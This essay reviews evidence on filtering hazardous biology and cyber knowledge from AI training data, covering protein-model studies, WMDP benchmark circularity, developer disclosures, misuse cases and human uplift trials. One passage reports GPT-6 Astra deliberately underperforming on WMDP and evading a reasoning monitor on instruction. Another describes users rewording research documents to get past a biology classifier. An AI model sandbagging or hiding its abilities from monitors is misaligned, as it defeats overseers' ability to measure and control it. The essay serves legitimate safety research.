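Developers of specialised biological models have used existing biological categories to decide what to exclude from training. The makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, tests how well this kind of exclusion works.

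A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids in a protein, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. The team defined six nested sets of proteins with the help of a public taxonomy:

- all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viral pathogens of concern
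- proteins from influenza A

Models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters were trained with each of the four broadest sets removed in turn. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of non-viral proteins. This separation is much cleaner than any achieved between hazardous and harmless virology in text.

Broadening the filter had surprisingly little extra effect. In the models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the one limited to human-infecting viruses, but raised the loss on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much. When the team removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly limited to those families. These results favour restricting a narrow band of data. They give less support to the idea that removing neighbouring knowledge also removes the target, since a model trained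 without one viral family could still learn another from that other family's sequences.

The average also overstates the filter's effect on most virus families. The team compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations change a protein, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.12. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, while the family that includes influenza viruses showed almost none. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, and a filter can only prevent a model from learning what it otherwise would have.

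Models can also learn about viral proteins from non-viral data. Filtering did less harm to predictions of a viral protein's stability than to predictions of how well the virus functions, probably because much of what determines stability is common to all proteins. Further training on non-viral laboratory data, which the filter allowed, restored part of what the models had lost on viral proteins, and training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of it at modest cost. Most of those sequences are public, so the researchers think developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data.

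Selecting proteins by taxonomy avoids having to judge each one. But taxonomy classifies by ancestry, and most viruses are harmless to people, while a dangerous bacterial toxin falls outside all six sets. The researchers say that their tests measure ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for such models.

### Larger models

In three of these studies, filtering had more effect as the models grew. This was true for medicine in the token-filtering study, for viruses in the protein study, and for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code in Roland and colleagues' study of models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do without the removed documents. As models grow, their progress depends more on facts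 specific to the subject, which a filtered model can't learn.

The trend might not hold for the leading models. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that a roughly constant number of bad documents is enough to influence a model of any size. If that also applies to hazardous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed share of the relevant documents will let through more than enough of them as datasets grow. The scaling results are also based mainly on how well models predict text or proteins. None of these experiments measured how much of the missing knowledge a leading model could recover by reasoning at length and looking things up.

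### The same benchmark as target and test

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP at nearly every step. WMDP's experts had chosen a set of papers, partly because they had written questions from them. The team built its blocklist from those papers, trained its classifier on them, and filtered out similar documents, then measured success with the WMDP questions. The team also used the forget corpus to try to restore the lost knowledge and to write the open-book test.

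They did set some papers aside when building the blocklist, and it caught 98% of those. The blocklist therefore works on papers it was not built from, but the same experts had selected these papers for the same reasons. A stricter test would build the blocklist without the papers behind the questions and see whether the score still fell. Outsiders can't run this test because Li and colleagues have not said which paper each question came from.

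Chen and colleagues' study is less circular. They used WMDP questions both to build the harmful half of their classifier test and to measure the final result, but they don't report training the chosen classifier on WMDP. Using the same benchmark twice also doesn't guarantee success, because Claude with the constitution was the best at recognising answers to WMDP questions, yet adding it to the filter didn't lower the trained model's WMDP score.

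The circularity does little damage to the claim that filtering can remove a chosen body of knowledge. It is natural to test that claim with questions about the chosen material, and the models could easily have learned the answers from documents the filter missed. The problem comes when someone treats the result as evidence that the choice was right. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of all hazardous knowledge lies in the areas WMDP covers, and that the filter removes a share $r$ of it there and a share $r'$ elsewhere. The total removed is

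$$cr + (1-c)\,r'$$

but the WMDP score gives information only about $r$. If WMDP covers half of the hazardous knowledge, a filter that removes 90% of that half and nothing else would remove 45% overall. Its WMDP score would be the same as that of a filter that removed 90% of everything.

O'Brien and colleagues say that real deployment requires precise boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that attempts to draw them usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. They write, "We do not confront this challenge here," and use WMDP as their target instead.

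The other studies are less circular because their targets are easier to define. Medical exam boards wrote the questions for the token-filtering study without knowing about the filter, and laboratories measured the effects of mutations without regard to which viruses someone might later exclude. But medicine is a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, and a taxonomy of viruses does not rank them by danger. An experiment on hazardous knowledge could be similarly independent if two groups of experts each defined a filter and wrote hidden questions, and each filter was tested with the other group's questions. If each filter lowered scores only on its own group's questions, the two groups would have removed different knowledge under the same name.

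## What developers report from released models

Companies that release leading models know what they removed from their training data and can see what people ask their models to do. Academic researchers lack both kinds of evidence. The companies have published little about either, so even basic facts, such as how much text a company filtered out, are usually not public.

### The filter behind gpt-oss

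In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, trained on trillions of tokens of text. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it filtered this text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model.

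In the card, OpenAI does not define hazardous knowledge, list its categories, or report how many documents it removed or the filter's error rate. Its description would fit either the broadest or the narrowest filter in *Deep Ignorance*, although the broadest removed nine times as much web text as the narrowest.

It is also unclear whether a filter from GPT-4o suits an open-weight model. OpenAI could block a request to GPT-4o or ban a user, but it cannot do either once people have downloaded a model, so it may need to remove more from that model's training data.

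OpenAI also downsampled several biology datasets by a factor of about two, according to its companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). This reduces the amount of biology text regardless of how hazardous each text is. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, it mainly removed rare, specialised facts. A fact that appeared in only one document had a 50% chance of disappearing, but a fact that appeared in five had a chance of only $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%.

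OpenAI has not published a comparison of gpt-oss with a copy trained on unfiltered data, which would be needed to measure the effect of these steps. Instead, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the filtered model. It rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, trained it to browse the web, and trained it on expert data relevant to biological risk. An internal advisory group concluded that the resulting model still fell short of "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI thinks a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

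This supports the decision to release the model but is weak evidence about the filter. Versions that no longer refused requests seemed able to assemble information on every stage of creating a biological threat, but they could also search the web, so they may have looked up what the filter had removed. The model also lacked factual knowledge in general. It answered 17% correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 23% for OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI attributes such results to the smaller size of the gpt-oss models, which could also lower their biology scores.

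OpenAI asked SecureBio, the model evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. None of the recommendations listed in the model card concerns the filter, so the review did not supply the details missing from OpenAI's disclosure.

In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, Goldman (2025) interviewed Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that worked on *Deep Ignorance*. Biderman said that OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly filter their data, but "who knows if they do it". She thinks they keep the details secret because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. Neither reason involves keeping information from attackers, which is the best argument for secrecy about a forget corpus. Anthropic has published a filtering experiment, but the experiment doesn't show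 that Anthropic filtered the data for any released Claude model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed even less about filtering for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It rates the model as High in biology and chemistry and as Critical, the next level up, in cybersecurity. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering in general and the reduction of personal information. The sections on dangerous capabilities and safeguards describe trained refusals, monitors that check conversations, account bans and wider access for vetted users. None of these sections mentions unlearning or a filter for weapons-relevant data. OpenAI may still have used such a filter, since it gave the gpt-oss filter only a couple of sentences.

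European Union rules require a public summary of a model's training data, but the summary adds little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions "safety filtering" without explaining what the company removed. The official form includes a question about how the developer removed illegal content, but research on dangerous viruses is mostly legal to publish, so a developer can answer in full without mentioning that research. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in an optional box for other information about data processing.

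The summary lists research repositories among the main sources, along with text that OpenAI generated with three earlier models. A filter that covered only web pages could miss hazardous knowledge in that generated text.

OpenAI also gave Astra 400 WMDP questions as part of a test of whether models can hide their abilities, and reports that Astra answered 84.8% correctly under normal conditions. If Astra guessed at random when it didn't know, it knew or could work out about 80% of the answers. So if OpenAI did filter Astra's data, the model could still recall or work out most of what WMDP tests. That could be deliberate, because a developer might remove only material more dangerous than a public benchmark contains.

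Astra's WMDP score fell to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught the deception on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately answered wrongly. Astra was following instructions, but the result shows that a capable model can score lower on WMDP without having lost any knowledge.

Amazon has also used WMDP to measure what a released model knows. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) places the model within the 40 to 90% range it describes as typical for leading systems. That range is too wide to show much about what Nova Premier knows. The paper lists radiochemical separations among the topics of the questions, although WMDP has no radiological section.

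OpenAI's main safeguards for Astra act on requests rather than on what the model knows, so the company can vary them by user. For example, it trained a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. SecureBio tested a safeguarded version of Astra on BioTIER, its benchmark of biology requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so Astra's stronger protection also blocked more harmless requests. OpenAI could publish these error rates without revealing exactly where the boundary lies, and a developer could do the same for a data filter.

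### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of people using Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish such evidence. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions and describes the people involved as working scientists who may not have intended any harm.

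| Research | Help from Claude | Response of Anthropic's biology classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing the chikungunya virus | Editing research documents, after the first requests failed | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting avian influenza to mammals | Planning studies and analysing data over several weeks | Confined the work to weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafting a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
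| Venom molecules, with the stated aim of finding new drugs | Building a catalogue and a system for generating variants | Largely did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Design work and progress reports | Largely did not intervene |

Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, is stronger than anything Anthropic claimed. In the article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, describes "an incredibly nuanced situation". Research on how a virus evades the immune system can help someone weaken the virus or preserve its ability to cause disease. Anthropic adds that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

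The users' secrecy is also ambiguous. They hid their locations, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their regions, so anyone there has to hide their location to use it at all. Anthropic cited this regional rule, not a rule about biology, when it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases. The toxin researcher also told Claude to be vague about which toxins were involved in progress reports. That is more suspicious, though a laboratory might do it to protect unpublished work.

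### What a forget corpus would have changed

The WMDP biology corpus would probably have covered the influenza case best, because enhanced pandemic pathogens are one of its categories. It would have covered the toxin and venom research poorly, because the WMDP experts concentrated on agents that spread from person to person. A developer could add documents on toxins and protein design, but drug researchers use the same knowledge to look for painkillers. Anthropic concludes that in such areas a classifier can't allow the benefits while preventing the harm, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. This problem is worse for a forget corpus, because the developer chooses its contents before any user makes a request.

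In the chikungunya case, after Anthropic banned the first accounts, the research continued in documents that emphasised the loss of biological functions instead of their gain. A filter based on enhancement terms could miss such documents even if the underlying work had not changed.

Much of Claude's help consisted of editing, data analysis and programming, which a model could still do if the hazardous documents were removed from its training data. An expert can also supply the missing science in the prompt, as the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* did, and a working virologist knows which papers to provide.

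Removal might have made more difference in two of the cases. The influenza researcher relied on Claude's knowledge of the scientific literature to plan experiments and interpret results, and Claude supplied the central hypothesis of the orthopoxvirus application. A model that had never learned this virology would probably have been less useful in both cases, and less useful to vaccine researchers too.

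Missing knowledge is also harder to get around than a ban, because opening a new account does not restore it. The chikungunya requests came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. However, the platform also sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Removal by one company would therefore do little to stop these users unless its competitors removed the same knowledge.

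In the same report, Anthropic describes rival developers secretly training their own models on Claude's answers. In its own research, it found that a model trained this way can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, but the finding suggests that some of the danger comes from general reasoning, which unlearning a corpus of virology papers would not remove.

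### Experts, novices and undetected users

Removing knowledge from a model should most hinder people who don't already have that knowledge. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns a novice who wants to produce a known threat. Anthropic designed its classifier with similar users in mind, which is why the classifier did not block the toxin research. The five cases instead involved trained scientists, some of whom were working on new compounds.

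Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical misuse, so they don't show that experts are the greater danger. A novice whose crude request the classifier blocked would be unlikely to appear among them. If experts were a tenth of the worrying users, but Anthropic was twenty times as likely to publish an expert's case as a novice's, about 70% of the published cases would involve experts.

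Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This is evidence that dual-use requests arrive mixed in with legitimate research. But a search of activity linked to research institutions will find professionals, so it can't show how many novices are trying to misuse the model.

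*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security experts. Their chief worry was that AI makes it easier for less-skilled actors and states to develop a weapon. This is a judgement about risk rather than a count of attempts, but Anthropic's cases don't contradict it.

Anthropic also can't report the users it failed to detect. Investigators couldn't see the content of the chikungunya platform's conversations because it used a service that keeps no record of them. People who disguise their purpose well are the least likely to appear in a company's report, and they may be the most dangerous.

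Even for the detected users, nobody knows how much the model's knowledge mattered. Anthropic judged that Claude gave the influenza researcher limited help, mostly clerical, but the researcher was using older models that were weaker in every respect, so the case can't show what a leading model would have contributed without its knowledge of virology. A developer could test this by giving the same requests to two versions of one model, with and without the hazardous knowledge, and asking experts to compare the answers. Anthropic reports no such comparison, and even this test wouldn't account for the papers and colleagues that a working scientist could turn to instead.

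## Human trials and expert tests of whether the proxy tracks misuse risk

To find out how much a model adds to the papers and websites a person could use anyway, researchers can run a randomised uplift trial. They assign people by chance to work with a language model or without one, give everybody the same task, and compare the results. Both groups can usually search the internet. If $p_{\text{model}}$ is the share of people who succeed with the model and $p_{\text{internet}}$ the share who succeed without it, the uplift is

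$$U = p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{internet}}$$

A question set such as WMDP measures only what the model can answer. A trial's result also depends on whether people ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and can carry out the advice. $U$ is negative if the model misleads people more than it helps them, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies improvement. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies on biological tasks as the strongest evidence of AI-enabled risk, but still includes question sets as weaker evidence.

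If WMDP scores track misuse risk, models that score higher should give people more help in building weapons. Researchers can't let anyone build a weapon to test this, so they have asked participants to write attack plans, do harmless laboratory work or answer exam questions. These tasks are also proxies, though they are often closer to the real activity than a multiple-choice test.

### Written plans in 2024

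RAND and OpenAI published the best-known early trials at the start of 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The models dated from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time). With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a large effect.

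OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

These trials provide little evidence about current models, but they are relevant to WMDP. GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions correctly, so a model could score near the top of the test while giving people little measurable help. Because that score was already high, the biology questions can measure little of the improvement in models since then.

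### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work took place at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over 39 four-hour sessions, each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that gene therapy researchers use.

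The staff gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-seven could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

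The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to a model did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

This result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did better on other measures. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

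Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a person with AI would be 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models of mid-2025 might have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The result still surprised people who had been following benchmark scores. According to one researcher's reflections on the trial (METR, 2026), o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike the experts who write benchmark questions, can't tell when an answer is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Both groups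 in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

A lack of manual skill seems the obvious reason for so many failures, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another in November 2026 when they examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task required people to choose suitable DNA fragments from a supplied set before doing any laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly. In fact, many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments with the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part of the task was therefore up to

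$$\frac{12}{29} \approx 41\% \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{12}{56} \approx 21\%$$

If all 60 had started with the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Wrong choices still stopped more people (31) than the later laboratory work did (17).

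This is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove knowledge, since novices evidently do worse when a model gives bad advice at a critical step. But that step required the model to analyse genetic sequences, which, like the WMDP questions on reading code, tests a skill more than a stored fact. A forget corpus of research papers might leave that skill intact.

The models in the trial are now several generations old. Four new ones appeared while it was running, and Anthropic has since gone from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5.1. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they identified and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift.

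### Novices answering questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices with much the same models but had them do all the work on a computer. The team, mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, recruited two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternately with and without models. Another 47 people with a technical background typically did one long coding or design task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

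The headline result, that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The table gives average scores on four of the tests, alongside the scores of experts who used the internet but no AI.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
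|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5 | 28 | 22 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10 | 41 | 31 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 17 | 78 | not reported |
| Long-form virology | 58 | 53 | not reported |

These gains are much larger than those Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory, probably mostly because the tasks were different. A novice can do better on a question set by copying the model's answer, and models working alone usually outscored the novices using them. The trial is good evidence that novices could get expert-level answers from 2025 models, and about 90% of those with models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. It is weaker evidence about real misuse because the researchers measured success with the same kind of questions that developers use to test models directly.

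The task in the last row is the exception. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper that described its central method, and the people with models did no better than the people without. This suggests that the models helped in the other tasks mainly by supplying knowledge that the participants didn't have. If so, removing that knowledge through unlearning would hinder a novice who doesn't know which paper to look for, but not someone who already has the paper. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and the models sometimes refused to help.

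### The Virology Capabilities Test as an alternative to WMDP

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a test of practical knowledge with dual-use potential that excludes explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, but Beam's developers used only the 107 that don't require interpreting an image.

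Each question has between four and ten statements, and the reader must select every correct one. If a question has $n$ statements, the chance of guessing the whole set is about

$$\frac{1}{2^n}$$

which is 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten. On WMDP it is always 25%. Choosing the longest option, which scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, also isn't enough when several options may be correct. Experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resource except AI and colleagues averaged only 22% on VCT.

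VCT is probably the better measure of practical help. Many of WMDP's biology questions come from published papers, which usually describe experiments that worked, while someone working in a lab often needs to know why an experiment failed. But VCT would be a harder target for unlearning. It has no forget corpus, and compiling one would be difficult because scientists often pass on troubleshooting advice in person. Every legitimate virologist also needs this advice, so removing it would harm more people than removing the history of bioweapons programmes would.

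Some evidence suggests that VCT scores track how much a model helps people. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a VCT score of 57% for that model and 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In a trial on virology protocols, people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, while people using Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The relationship is loose, however, because people using the still older Opus 4.5 made 5.6, fewer than with Opus 4.6.

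VCT can no longer distinguish well between the leading models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Opus 5, all more than twice the experts' average. On an earlier version, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 56%, so a change in how Anthropic ran the test reversed their order. Ho and Berg (2025) had already warned in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that models quickly reach the top of public benchmarks, and that it is unclear what this means for biological risk.

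Developers are still looking for tests closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data. OpenAI reasons that tests built from images in published papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

### Newer trials and the areas WMDP leaves out

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran the largest trial of attack planning. They recruited 527 people with a little scientific education and assigned each to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Some planned an attack using only the internet, some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and some made a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

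The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. They also asked experts whether the plans reflected instruction as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.

| Field | Plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift | Average estimated chance of delivering the weapon |
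|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% |

The chemical and radiological rows show why a test of a model's answers can be a poor guide to uplift. The model gave expert-level instruction about equally often in both fields, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as uplift. One possible reason is that people could find good chemical information without the model. A question set can't detect this because it has no comparison group of people working without the model.

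Amazon confirmed uplift only in the radiological field, and WMDP has no radiological questions. A developer could therefore have unlearned everything WMDP covers, and lowered the model's WMDP score, without affecting that result.

Nobody in the trial carried out the plans, so the chances of delivery are expert guesses. With around 45 people in each group, a real but modest effect could easily fall short of the threshold. In at least one field, the model's help had significant effects in opposite directions for new plans and revised plans, which suggests the benefit depends on how people use it.

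In June 2026, Anthropic reported smaller exercises with a version of Claude Mythos 5 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic found significant uplift, but the comparison group was very small. In another, five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user, planned a catastrophic biological scenario with the model. They reported the most help with delivery and the least with acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps.

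This is another poor match for WMDP, whose experts limited the biology questions about release because they considered the subject too sensitive. However, only five teams took part, and they judged the model's help themselves. If other trials confirm the pattern, the proxy is weakest where models help most, and adding the missing questions would mean publishing the material the experts withheld.

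A user's expertise also affects how much a model helps. Anthropic's testers of Mythos 5.1 saw it present guesses as figures and make errors of scale. People who knew how to challenge the model usually caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. It also warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratories.

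### Whether knowledge is the real barrier

Some sceptics doubt that information from models matters much for biological weapons, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological risk. That conclusion was reasonable given the evidence at the time, which was mostly studies like RAND's and OpenAI's, but it is of little use for judging the models of 2026. In 2025, Ho and Berg found that developers' tests still did not fully rule out the most sceptical positions.

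*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. It discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work, but Brent and McKelvey chose it because he succeeded, and making an explosive is a different task from growing a virus. He also did this years before chatbots existed, so if written instructions are enough, an attacker may be able to find them without AI.

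Part of the disagreement arises because people use "tacit knowledge" for very different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak rank these skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, and that learning to run a protocol or recognise common failures takes weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They regard this last skill as a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

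The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive, which many scientists would have expected to require a teacher. But only 6.6% of that group completed all three core tasks, even though staff supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so basic skills may be hard to combine even when each is easy to learn.

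The two sides are easier to reconcile if one treats an attack as a chain. Suppose that $k$ is the chance that a person has the right knowledge, $m$ the chance that they then obtain the materials and equipment, and $h$ the chance that they then succeed in the laboratory. Their overall chance is

$$P = k \times m \times h$$

If a model raises $k$ from 0.4 to 0.8, $P$ doubles whatever $m$ and $h$ are. If $m \times h$ is only 0.01, for example, $P$ rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. The sceptics would then be right that almost every attempt fails, even though twice as many succeed, as their opponents say. Removing the knowledge from the model would reverse that increase if people couldn't get it elsewhere. The formula ignores the fact that a model that helps with troubleshooting also raises $h$.

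Li and colleagues replied to the sceptics partly by predicting that automation and outsourcing may reduce the physical obstacles. The newer evidence doesn't test that prediction, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and had people do the work by hand.

They also argued that some knowledge helps people get around those obstacles, and the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic's biology teams reported that Mythos 5 gave relatively little help with acquisition, but its chemistry experts named acquisition planning as one of the model's strengths. Both groups also found the model good at comparing candidate agents, which supports the argument that knowledge helps an attacker choose a more dangerous one. These findings don't show that the model's advice would have worked in practice.

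### Factual knowledge and agents in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, researchers can safely test whether an attack works by having participants attack computers set up for the purpose. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues did this at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks, half of them with AI models, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

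AI access generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole attack. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical training. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and the researchers think AI gave them the basic skills or the motivation to continue.

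The models' refusals probably reduced these effects. Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, whereas Active Site had turned the safety classifiers off. Someone using an open-weight model that doesn't refuse might gain more from the same knowledge.

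Trials of people using chatbots also cover a shrinking part of the risk. An AI agent can run programs, read the results and try again, so its user may need to do little more than name a target. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity for reasons that have little to do with how well a novice follows written advice.

In 2024, factual questions were already a poor guide to whether a model could find and exploit a security flaw, and they are probably a worse one now. An agent doing this has to plan, test its ideas and recover from mistakes over many steps, while a WMDP question only requires choosing one of four options. The questions on reading code and network data come closest to testing this ability, since agents rely on those skills. But a leading model can be expected to do well on them, so a high score no longer distinguishes a model that can carry out an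 attack from one that can only explain it.

A low score is more informative if the model has no tools. A model that can't read low-level code will struggle to exploit a flaw in it. But an agent that has only lost some facts about hacking techniques can look them up or work them out by experiment, so a low score after unlearning is much less reassuring. This is an inference from what the two tasks require, and a direct check would compare models' WMDP cybersecurity scores with the share of test attacks the same models complete as agents, before and after unlearning.

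### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have compared people using a model with people using the same model after a developer removed the target knowledge. The existing trials compare AI with no AI, or one model with another. They can show that a model helps, but not how much of the help comes from the knowledge in a forget corpus rather than from general reasoning, clear explanation or web search.

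A trial with three groups could answer this. One group would have only the internet, one the full model, and one the reduced model. If the full model helps at all, the share of its uplift that removal prevents is

$$\frac{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{reduced}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{internet}}}$$

A value near 1 would mean that removal eliminated the uplift, and a value near 0 would mean that it made no difference. O'Brien and colleagues have already released pairs of models trained with and without hazardous biology, but the models are probably too weak to help anyone much in a laboratory.

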